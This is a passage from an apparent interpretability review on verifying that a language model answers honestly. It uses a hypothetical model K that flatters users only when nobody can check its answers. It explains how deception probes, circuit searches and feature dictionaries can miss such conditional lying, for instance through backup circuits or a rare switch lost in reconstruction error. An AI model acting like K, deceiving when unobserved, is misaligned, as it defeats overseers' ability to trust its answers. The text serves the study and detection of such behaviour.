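A one-way transfer is ambiguous because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only overlap. Still, the differences in score can be large. In one task, the model reads where several objects are and then must name the object in a particular box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions, where 1 means that it fully reproduces the model's performance, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

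Rai and colleagues also showed that a successful circuit can combine two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on arithmetic scored −0.17 on the box task, and one found on the box task scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit found on an equal mixture of both scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task, as good as or better than the specialised circuits. Nearly all of its connections were also in at least one of those circuits.

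A tester who looks for "the question-answering circuit" in K could make the same mistake. If the prompts mix questions that somebody can check with questions that nobody can, the search may return one circuit that contains both of K's rules and reproduces K's answers very well. The score would not show that there are two rules. Rai and colleagues suggest first grouping the prompts by which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, to be tested by transfer.

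### Self-repair and tests by removal

Some alternative circuits do little until another part fails. In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified attention heads in GPT-2 that copy the right name to the output, and backup heads that stay largely inactive until the main ones are ablated. In 2023, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues described a broader version, which they called the hydra effect. When they ablated an important head or layer, other components compensated.

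Self-repair makes it hard to interpret a removal that changes nothing. If a tester removes T from one place in an honest model and a backup takes over, the answers stay the same, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use T. In K, a backup may take over when the tester removes the main flattery circuit, so that circuit appears to have had no role.

Redundancy causes the same problem even when both circuits are active all along, as in the example of X and Y. Bayat Makou and colleagues compare it to overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce an effect, so removing any one changes little. For example, someone who tested the three connections in Chen and colleagues' chain one at a time would have dismissed them all, because removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two cut it to about 31%.

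An inactive backup does not breach the honesty target while the model is unchanged, because P does not affect the answer through it. But the backup matters to developers who plan to edit the model. After they disable a flattery circuit, they should test the edited model again from the beginning, including on questions that nobody can check.

The four-question test avoids some of this trouble because it changes M, not the circuits that use it. If X and Y both read M, the swap turns on both at once, as long as the tester swaps M before the routes divide. The tester then sees the flattery without finding either circuit.

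### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their own results, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it predicts what the system does and allows people to control it. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and physicists can use either without first deciding between them.

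The reply is convincing for many purposes. A team that monitors a model needs a reading of T that reliably predicts its answers, and loses nothing if another reading would work equally well. Looking for the single true circuit may also be hopeless. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and it is hard to see why one extra neuron should disqualify an otherwise good explanation.

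The reply is less convincing for prohibitions, because "control" can mean producing a behaviour or preventing it, and the purpose of a safety target is prevention. In the version of K with two flattery circuits, a researcher who knows only about X can make the model flatter people by activating X, but can't make it stop by disabling X. An explanation can therefore let people predict and produce a behaviour without letting them prevent it.

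The honesty target allows more than one explanation, as long as all those that pass the tests agree about P. If one places T in layer 14 and another in layer 18, and neither includes a route from P to the answer, the tester doesn't have to choose between them. If only one includes such a route, the tester has to find an intervention for which the two predict different answers, and run it.

### Checks to run

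The most direct check is to look for other circuits that do the same job without sharing connections. After finding a circuit for flattery, the tester searches again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's connections, as Chen and colleagues did. The search uses questions where the truth is unwelcome and nobody can check the answer. The tester then disables the circuits separately and together. If the flattery stops only when all of them are disabled, the circuits can substitute for one another. If disabling any one of them stops it, they may be several descriptions of the same mechanism.

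Repeating the search also shows which connections are stable. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Their 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, roughly ten hours per circuit, in models far smaller than commercial ones. When testing a circuit, they also advise keeping only the connections that the search selected. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component. Doing so raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points and made incomplete circuits look nearly complete.

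Candidates for T, P or M also need a content-matched control. For T, the tester replaces the candidate's value with its value on another question that has the same format and the same hints about the asker's hopes. The tester does this once with a question that has the same T and once with a question that has a different T. Only the second swap should change the answer. Yavuz's capital-city neurons would fail this check, although they passed the comparison with random neurons.

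Using several types of ablation also helps, because they remove different things. Zero ablation removes the whole signal, including any constant part that the model needs, and may put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes the variation. Resampling inserts a value from another prompt, which keeps the signal realistic but changes its content. In Yavuz's capital-city experiment, zero ablation had a large effect while the other two had almost none, which revealed that the signal lacked question-specific content.

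Differences between the methods need careful interpretation. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, connections specific to one frequency band helped slightly more on their own band under resampling, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, but this advantage disappeared under zero ablation. Zero ablation had reduced the larger models' accuracy to almost nothing, which left little room for any difference to appear. A tester should therefore report the model's remaining accuracy under each method alongside the effect of interest.

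A failed search for a second flattery circuit is evidence that none exists only to the extent that the search would have found one. These studies looked for circuits that handle names, copied tokens and simple facts, in models of at most eight billion parameters, so they tell us little about how easily the same methods would find flattery circuits. A tester can check this by training a model to have two flattery circuits, confirming by ablation that either one alone is enough to produce flattery, and asking a colleague who knows about only one of them to search for another.

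## Checking what else the same circuit does

One circuit can also do several jobs. Suppose a tester finds activations that represent "this statement is false". They probably occur when the model lies, but also when it spots somebody else's lie, marks a quiz answer wrong or writes a villain's dialogue. A target that forbade these activations would rule out fiction and fact-checking along with lying. Disabling them might leave the model unable to correct anyone's mistakes.

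Adding the requirement that the model know the statement is false doesn't help much. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes untruths from lies, which require the speaker to know the right answer, and allows for statements that are true only within a fiction. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that actors and novelists also knowingly say false things, and they expect their audience to know it. Whether a statement is a lie depends partly on its purpose, which the activity of one part of the model doesn't show.

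### Components that several tasks share

A common criticism of early circuit research was that each circuit explained only one task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT2-Medium. One was indirect object identification, in which the model chooses between two names. In the other, the model reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must then give the pencil's colour. Of the 32 attention heads important for at least one task, 25 (78%) were important for both.

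The two tasks also use similar steps. In both, some heads detect a repeated word, such as the name or "pencil", and at the end "mover" heads copy a word from the text to the output. In between, the name task relies on "inhibition" heads, which steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while the colour task relies on heads that steer them towards the right object.

The inhibition heads that help with the name task were also active in the colour task, but there they spread their signal over all the colours and slightly hurt performance. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that this part of the network worked as it does in the name task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

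*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews this and later work and advises against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting. Even when two tasks do share components, the overlap is ambiguous, because the tasks may share an algorithm or the components may be ones that every task needs.

### Consistency and specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested five models with two to four billion parameters to distinguish between these possibilities. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the name task, finding an object's colour in a passage, and an easier and a harder set of science exam questions.

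They took 1,000 prompts for each task and paired each prompt with an altered version that had a different answer. For every unit in the network, they estimated how much patching in its activation from the altered prompt would affect the answer. The top 10% of units formed that prompt's circuit, and the task's circuit contained the units in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) as the units, and once with single MLP neurons.

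They then calculated three measures:

- **Reuse** is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. If S is the task's circuit and C_i is the circuit for prompt i, it is the mean of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|. High reuse means that the circuit is consistent.
- **Necessity** is (accuracy without a control set − accuracy without the circuit) / (accuracy of the intact model). The control set is a random selection of units from outside the circuit, with the same number of units and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. It allows for the damage that removing any set of that size would do.
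- **The specificity gap** is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when each of the other five tasks' circuits is removed.

Suppose a model gets 100% on a task, 90% with the control set removed and 30% with the task's circuit removed. The circuit's necessity is 0.6, but that doesn't show on its own that the circuit performs the task. If removing any other task's circuit also reduces accuracy to 30%, the specificity gap is zero, and the model apparently needs this circuit for the task no more than it needs the others.

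Li and Subramani estimated the units' effects with two methods. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages gradients along a path between the two prompts, and RelP (relevance patching) uses a modified gradient calculation.

| Unit | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
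| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components therefore recur from prompt to prompt but are hardly specific to their task. Building circuits from neurons instead makes them much more specific, but few of the same neurons recur. Replacing activations with their average instead of zero gave a similar pattern.

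The result for components depends partly on their size. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a tenth of the components is 24. On addition prompts, nearly all of the 24 that EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. Removing almost every MLP block would ruin any task, so this result doesn't rule out a small group of heads that is specific to one task. Addition was also a partial exception, because components in its circuit but not in another task's were responsible for 95% of its accuracy, and removing them lowered accuracy on the other tasks by only 25%.

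Both methods show the same contrast between components and neurons, but they identify different sets of units as important. For the same model and task, their component circuits shared only 23% of the units that appeared in either, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did, so anyone who writes "the flattery circuit" into a target has to specify the method for finding it.

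### Choosing the size of the unit

A target that refers to a whole MLP block refers to a component the model probably uses for nearly everything. In one of the Llama models, 17 components belonged to all six tasks' circuits. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the prompt. A developer who disabled such components to stop system K from flattering when nobody can check would also damage its arithmetic.

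Naming neurons has the opposite problem, because the neurons that matter for one question mostly differ from those that matter for the next. Li and Subramani found that sparse autoencoder features, which researchers often hope will be better units, behaved much like neurons in Gemma 2 2B. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and specificity was about the same.

Looking for features that a task's prompts share can also mislead a tester. In the name task, removing the 256 features in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani concluded that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between prompts. A tester who collects the units common to all flattery prompts could likewise end up with units that detect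 the wording of those prompts.

Directions in the activations may be a better choice, since a direction can involve many neurons without taking up a whole block. Li and Subramani say their findings apply less directly to methods that modify directions, but a direction should still have to pass the same two tests. A direction that carries P, what the asker wants to hear, should recur on history and medical questions, and changing it should affect flattery more than unrelated tasks.

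Tasks that also need P, such as breaking bad news gently, are a harder and more useful comparison for a flattery circuit than unrelated tasks such as addition. Even neuron circuits overlapped for the two sets of science questions, so a circuit may look specific only because no closely related task was tested. A sensible approach is to start with large units and use smaller ones until the circuit is specific, then check that it still recurs on new questions. There may be no unit size that meets both conditions. Li and Subramani found none on their short-answer tasks, though larger models may have room for more separate circuits.

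### What deception probes respond to

Probes that read truth or deception from activations raise the same problem in practice. Researchers usually score them by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks everything backwards scores 0.

Some probes score very high on new kinds of deception. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model said something it believed to be false. They tested the probes on models fine-tuned to have a hidden goal and to deny it. The same denial could be a lie from one model and honest from another. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts offered no way to tell which was which, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. This is strong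 evidence that activations contain information about lying that the text lacks. However, results varied between hidden goals, and the lowest score was 0.63.

A probe with a high AUROC can also miss most of what it is meant to detect when the threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it detected only 18.9% of the runs that contained falsification.

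Probes also react to honest text that resembles deception, which is a more serious problem for the honesty target. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction and a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. The prompt told the model to protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes.

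The way researchers train this probe may explain the mistake. They give a model the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, then train the probe to identify which instruction preceded the statement, not whether the statement is false. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that such a probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie, and they recommend separate probes for separate kinds of deception.

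Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise warn that villainous personas, role-play or high-stakes vocabulary can trigger a deception probe. They tested two published probes on honest text written to keep these surface features, and the probes produced false positives. They argue that this shows a correlation establishes little about what causes deception.

Probes may also track obedience, since truthful answers are usually obedient too and a probe can learn either property. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked for the sum of 7 + 6 in square brackets. They compared the activations for "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with those for "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On a set of such examples, all but one of the earlier probes they tested on Llama 3.3 70B scored below chance.

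They also had models answer as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and fictional wizards. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so a model that answers in character as a wizard counts as lying. This definition makes sense if the aim is to catch false information whatever its purpose, but not if the target concerns sincere answers.

In their first comparison, true answers always followed an ordinary prompt and false ones a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the persona. One probe reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?". Its score fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both kinds of answer followed the same persona prompt. Their own probe, which scored 0.976 in that second comparison, had been trained partly on questions where the instructions required the wrong answer, so that answering truthfully meant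 disobeying. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the tests for known confusions, including obedience, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed a persona prompt.

### Truth or the coming answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a confusion that matters especially for finding T, what the model represents as true. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

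| | The secret bit is 1 | The secret bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| An ally asks | Truth 1, answer 1 | Truth 0, answer 0 |
| A rival asks | Truth 1, answer 0 | Truth 0, answer 1 |

In the top row, the truth and the answer the game prescribes are always the same. If researchers train a probe only on allies, the data can't determine which of the two it has learned, and more questions from allies don't help, because the probe scores perfectly either way. In the bottom row the two are opposites, so a probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

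Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train a Gemma model until it lied to rivals every time. The truth could still be read from the last layer, where a probe trained on both ally and rival rows scored 1.000. A probe trained only on ally rows scored 0.006 for the truth when rivals asked, which means it scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

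Training on allies doesn't always produce this reversal. In one test on a Llama model, two probes were both perfect on new questions from allies. On the same questions from rivals, one scored 0.080 for the truth and the other scored 0.986.

For a tester of the honesty target, quiz questions correspond to the top row. K's answer (A) equals T whenever M = 1, meaning the model represents somebody as able to check. A probe trained on quiz questions could therefore have found A while the tester believes it has found T. This mistake would make K look honest even on questions that nobody can check, because K's answer would always match the supposed T. If the tester then changed P while holding the supposed T fixed, the answer wouldn't change, because the tester would be holding the answer itself fixed.

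To avoid this, the tester needs examples from the bottom row, where the model says something other than what it represents as true. K's own lies are hard to collect because K lies only where nobody can check. The tester can instead instruct the model to answer quiz questions wrongly, though instructed lies may differ from spontaneous ones. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found that the two overlap in Llama 3.1 70B. Probes trained on instructed deception were 89% accurate on spontaneous deception, compared with 93% for probes trained on spontaneous cases.

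Jayabahu's result has limits too. The probe trained on both rows had about twice as many examples, and it may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a version where a model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, such a probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying, at least in that version.

### Naming a role instead of a part

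Even when a probe reads the truth correctly, the model may not use that information. When Jayabahu pushed the Gemma model's activations along the direction that read the bit perfectly, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Luikham, by contrast, found that probes for spontaneous deception were only 53% accurate at the last token of the prompt, barely better than guessing. Yet a direction taken from that position turned 86% of the model's fabricated answers honest, compared with 35% for random directions.

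Reading and control sometimes go together, but a tester has to check this in each case. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that pushing activations from the average for false sentences towards the average for true ones tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after misleading false sentences.

A target can deal with both problems by naming a role, meaning what feeds a variable and what the variable drives. Merullo and colleagues described attention heads this way. A mover head is one that copies the word it attends to, and this description fits whether the word is a name or a colour. For a variable that represents "this statement is false", the roles might be:

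| Activity | What feeds the variable | What it drives | Does it breach the honesty target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to please someone | T and the answer the asker hopes for | The model's own answer | Yes |
| Correcting a mistake | T and somebody else's statement | The correction | No |
| Writing a villain's lie | The facts of the story and the villain's line | The other characters' reactions | No |

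The variable may be the same direction in all three rows, so a rule about the direction alone could not separate them. In terms of roles, the honesty target could read:

When somebody sincerely asks a factual question, the variable that drives the answer must change with the model's evidence and stay the same if only the asker's hopes or the chance that somebody can check the answer changes.

This wording also helps a tester notice when they have mistaken A for T. In K, the variable that drives the answer changes with the asker's hopes when nobody can check, whatever the tester has labelled it. The tester therefore has to change the evidence, P and M one at a time and record whether the variable changes. They also have to replace the variable's value and record what happens to the answer. If they plan to edit the variable, they should also record how replacing its value affects fiction, corrections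 and tactful replies.

The activations may also contain information about what caused an answer. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then repeated the questions without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could predict this from the activations of the first run, but written explanations generated from the same activations revealed little of it. A tester could train a similar probe for the asker's hopes, labelling each answer by whether it changes when hints about those hopes are removed. The tester would still need to try the probe on new topics and phrasings, because it might have learned to recognise pushy askers instead of answers that depend on the asker's hopes.

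## Accounting for computation the description leaves out

Suppose a tester has found the variable that drives the model's answer and has checked what feeds it. "A = T", the claim that the answer follows what the model represents as true, still describes only part of what happens in the network. Everything else the network does is unexplained computation, and it can be in three places:

- **Network variables that the translation map ignores.** In the thirteen-variable network described earlier, four units belonged to no high-level variable. They were harmless because they only passed on information that the description already covered. A unit that carries M, the model's sense that somebody can check, would not be harmless if the map ignored it.
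- **Inputs on which the high-level model predicts wrongly.** The description may fit most questions and fail on a particular kind.
- **Activation that a feature dictionary fails to reconstruct.** The features of a sparse autoencoder are one such dictionary. They never reproduce the activations perfectly, and the difference has no label.

### A breach that fits into 2.5%

Suppose K, the system that flatters when nobody can check, treats 5% of questions as uncheckable, and that T differs from P, what the asker wants to hear, on half of those. Out of 1,000 questions, K's answer matches T on the 950 checkable ones and on 25 of the other 50. The description "A = T" is right on 97.5% of questions, which most researchers would consider excellent. But K breaches the honesty target only on the 25 questions the description gets wrong, so the description misses all of the forbidden behaviour.

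An honest model that errs at random on 2.5% of questions would get the same score as K. But on uncheckable questions where the truth is unwelcome, the honest model still follows T 97.5% of the time, while K never does. A developer should therefore report the error separately for each kind of question that matters to the target, since the average is the same for both models.

### Three measures with different denominators

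Researchers usually score a feature dictionary by its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If x is an activation vector, x̂ the dictionary's reconstruction and x̄ the average activation vector, then

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²).

Attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt, give a different measure, called the replacement score. To build a graph, researchers replace the model's MLP blocks with transcoders, which are trained to approximate the blocks' outputs using sparse features. Wherever a transcoder's output differs from the original block's, they add an error node that supplies the difference. The graph then reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, partly because of the error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing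 through an error node.

For circuits, the usual measure is faithfulness:

(circuit's score − baseline) / (full model's score − baseline),

where the baseline is the score after ablation or on a corrupted prompt. *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a reference page on causal tests, gives a formula of this kind for patching and warns that the result depends on the ablation method and the prompts. Suppose the full model prefers the right answer by 4 points and the circuit by 3. If zero ablation leaves a preference of 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 75%. If mean ablation leaves a preference of 2, it is 50%, although the circuit is the same.

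*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, collects published figures for what feature dictionaries leave out. The models named in the survey all date from 2024.

| Model | What the figure is a share of | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Variance of activations in a middle layer | At most 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Variance of activations in layer 20 | 18.6%, extrapolated to an unlimited dictionary |
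| An 18-layer research model | Weighted influence from prompt to output | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts the researchers tried to explain | About three quarters, by their own judgement |

The Gemma figure comes from a curve fitted to dictionaries of different sizes, FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^−0.317. The curve gives an FVU of 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. The constant 0.186 is an extrapolation, and nobody has proved that a better method can't get below it.

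These models shouldn't be ranked by the last column, because its rows measure different things. Even two scores for the same graphs can change by very different amounts. Letting the 18-layer model's transcoders write to several layers at once raised the replacement score from 0.37 to 0.61, but raised the completeness score only from 0.78 to 0.80. The new graphs had shorter paths, which pass through fewer error nodes.

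Variance is also a poor guide to what matters for behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split a model's vectors for various concepts into two parts. The smaller part, built from directions chosen for their effect on the output, typically held only 6 to 7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped this part between two concepts, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the larger part did so in 5%. Shi and colleagues found no replication of this experiment. Braun and colleagues found that the direction with the most variance at one site had no effect on the output after the first position in the text, though a dictionary had used 593 features for it.

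Rare properties are especially easy to lose because they have little variance. The variance of a variable that equals 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise is q(1 − q). If M is 0 on 5% of questions, its variance is 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for a property that is present half the time. If a layer carried M and a thousand properties that were each present half the time, all independent and equally strong, a dictionary that dropped M entirely would raise its FVU by only about 0.02 percentage points. The description could therefore omit K's switch without anyone noticing the change in the score.

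### Is the remainder mostly noise?

There is some evidence that the remainder is mostly noise. Gao and colleagues found that the error of sparse autoencoders levels off above zero as the dictionaries grow, and they suggested that activations contain an unstructured component. As a check, they trained dictionaries on purely random data and found that adding features barely reduced the error.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how random the error is. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors from each of several Gemma and Llama models and fitted linear functions to predict the dictionary's error, and the size of that error, from the activation. On held-out vectors, these predictions explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary, and between 70% and 95% of the variation in its size.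 Larger dictionaries also mostly had high error on the same passages of text as smaller ones. These patterns show that at least part of the error depends on the input.

Shi and colleagues caution that the 15–72% figure averages the scores for individual coordinates, so it is not a share of the total error. They add that a predictable error need not consist of features anyone could interpret.

The part of the error that a linear function can't predict looks more like noise. It stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, and new dictionaries trained on it left a larger fraction of variance unexplained (0.59) than ones trained on the predictable part (0.54). But it did affect the model, because when Engels and colleagues added either part back to the dictionary's reconstruction, the model recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size.

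This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any disturbance of that size might harm the model. Earlier work had found that dictionary errors do more damage than random disturbances of equal size, but two follow-ups found no excess damage when they instead compared the errors with disturbances based on the difference between two real activations. The survey also reports a more telling experiment by Marks and colleagues, who found that removing the error nodes from the model's main stream of activations severely disrupted the circuit they had found.

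The claim that the remainder is mostly noise is probably wrong about the predictable part and unproven for the rest. Even if it were true, it would not settle the safety question, because the experiments average over ordinary text and a remainder that is 99% noise could still contain M. Errors concentrate on particular passages, so a tester should at least measure FVU separately on questions whose answers nobody can check.

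### Sorting the inputs

When a description is partly right, it helps to know where it fails. The bucketing method of Li and colleagues (May 2026) finds this out in four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly, so that the model's mistakes don't get mixed up with mistakes in the description.
2. Find a candidate location for a high-level variable, for example with DAS.
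3. Swap the variable's value between every pair of inputs, in both directions. Link two inputs if both swaps turn out as the description predicts, then search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. This is the explained bucket.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, and look at what separates the buckets.

Li and colleagues tried this on a small GPT-2 model they had trained to compute "(x and y) or z". Their first description included only the output and no internal variables. DAS found an early location that seemed to hold the output, with an IIA of about 0.78. In the explained bucket, however, "x and y" was always false and the output equaled z, so the location apparently held z rather than the output. They therefore added "x and y" to the description as a variable, found where the model stored it, and repeated the procedure, which led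 them to x. The final description was the original formula rather than "(x or z) and (y or z)", which gives the same outputs through different steps.

The method also works on models not trained for the purpose. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct was given ten short statements about people filling containers and had to identify who filled a particular one. The proposed description was that the model looks up the statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were linked, but the explained bucket was mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one. A classifier using the model's internal features could pick out new inputs on which the description had an IIA of 98%.

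A bucket can also give a misleadingly high score. In Llama-3.1-8B, a subspace that was supposed to hold a city's language had an IIA of only 14.3%, but bucketing found separate groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with scores around 98%. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so these scores are hardly evidence that the subspace holds the language. For the honesty target, every bucket should therefore contain both questions with T = 1 and questions with T = 0.

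For K, two of the method's settings need to change. If "correct" means that the answer matches T, the first step discards the 25 questions out of 1,000 on which K flatters. The swaps can still expose K on the 25 remaining uncheckable questions, because replacing T there doesn't change K's answer. Each of those questions is linked only to the checkable questions with the same T, about half of them. But the 98% threshold is loose enough for the explained bucket to include all 950 checkable questions and 19 of these 25. If the tester instead starts with equal numbers of checkable and uncheckable questions, the bucket has room for only about 10 of the 250 uncheckable ones left after the first step, which makes the split obvious.

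The tester can now add M and P to the description, which gives K's actual rule. The revised description shows that the model fails the target, but the target should stay the same.

### When the mix of questions changes

A description's accuracy also depends on which questions people ask. If a share u of questions cannot be checked, and the truth is unwelcome on a share d of those, "A = T" describes K correctly on 1 − ud of all questions, or 97.5% when u = 5% and d = 50%. If the company then sells the model as a personal adviser and u rises to 40%, accuracy falls to 80%, though nothing inside the model has changed.

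*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) studies this problem for causal models in general. It defines abstraction error as how far the simple model's results differ from the translated results of the detailed model under matching interventions. An abstraction is approximate if this error is above zero. An exact abstraction needs zero error in only one fixed environment, meaning one distribution of background conditions, while a uniform abstraction needs it in every environment. The paper proposes a compromise that covers all environments within a chosen distance of the observed one.

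Their algorithm repeatedly looks for the shift within that distance that hurts the translation most, then adjusts the translation to reduce the damage. They also prove a limit on the damage. Let e be the mismatch without any shift, r₁ and r₂ the largest shifts allowed in the detailed and simple models, and s the most that the translation can magnify a change. Then the worst-case average squared error is at most the average, over interventions, of

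(e + r₂ + s·r₁)².

For example, if e = 1, s = 2, r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0, the squared error can rise from 1 to at most 4.

On heavily corrupted images of coloured digits, the method had an average error of 215 with protection against shifts in the data and 22,201 without it. On data from battery manufacturing, the improvement was much smaller than the variation between runs. In the linear simulations, the unprotected version was slightly better when the data did not shift.

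Felekis and colleagues tested linear translations between fairly small causal models whose graphs were known in advance, a setting far from language models. Their idea of stating the range of conditions is still useful for a target, but the range must include the conditions that matter. If a tester starts from quiz questions and allows only small shifts around them, K passes because every question in the range is still checkable.

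### Estimating the effect by scrubbing

Metrics such as FVU measure how much the description leaves out. Causal scrubbing tests whether the omitted part affects behaviour. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) treats a description as a claim about which activations are interchangeable. If a part represents T according to the description, the algorithm replaces that part's activations with ones from a random input that has the same value of T. If the part doesn't matter according to the description, the algorithm uses activations from any random input. It makes all the replacements at once, working backwards from the output, and then measures how much of the model's performance remains.

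The researchers' explanation of a small model that checks whether brackets balance recovered between 72% and 88% of the model's performance across three increasingly detailed versions. For the attention heads that continue repeated sequences, the standard explanation recovered 35%, and a revised one recovered 86%. On this scale, 100% is the original model's performance, and for the bracket model 0% is its performance against shuffled labels.

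A description can get a perfect score despite a serious omission. Suppose we scrub K under the description "A = T" and measure performance by agreement with T. The algorithm preserves T and takes M and P from a random question. M is 0 in 5% of cases, and if P is equally likely to be 1 or 0, it differs from T in half of those. The scrubbed K therefore agrees with T 97.5% of the time, the same as the original. The description recovers 100% of performance while leaving out the switch because scrubbing moves the flattery to other questions without changing the total. A tester can catch this by comparing the answers question by question. The original and scrubbed versions of K disagree on about 4.9% of questions, while scrubbing never changes the answers of the honest system H.

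Redwood Research acknowledged that the method can fail to reject false explanations and can't distinguish features that always occur together in the data. A co-author later wrote that they no longer knew what the percentages meant, and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs on which the model fails.

### Bounding the effect by proof

Replacing the remainder at random shows what it usually does, but for a prohibition it would be better to know the most it could do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) replace the unexplained parts with whichever values would most reduce the model's performance. If the model still gets an input right, no behaviour of those parts could have made it fail on that input. Counting such inputs gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

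The method was tested on 151 one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These models attend much more strongly to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Running them on all 16.8 million possible sequences showed an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that split the model into its separate paths guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3% with about four million times less computation. Shorter proofs relied more heavily on the interpretation, and a typical one guaranteed 70%. This fell to 35% when errors were added up less carefully.

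The guarantees weaken because small errors can add up in a proof even when they are harmless in the model. The size of the numbers explains all but a tiny remainder of one matrix in the model. But that matrix is a product of several others, each with its own small remainder. If a proof assumes that these remainders combine in the worst possible way, the total error it allows for is orders of magnitude larger than the real one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't add up in practice.

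Some of the same researchers have since helped extend compact proofs to modular addition and to the permutation networks discussed earlier. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to using them on larger models is that people have written the proofs by hand.

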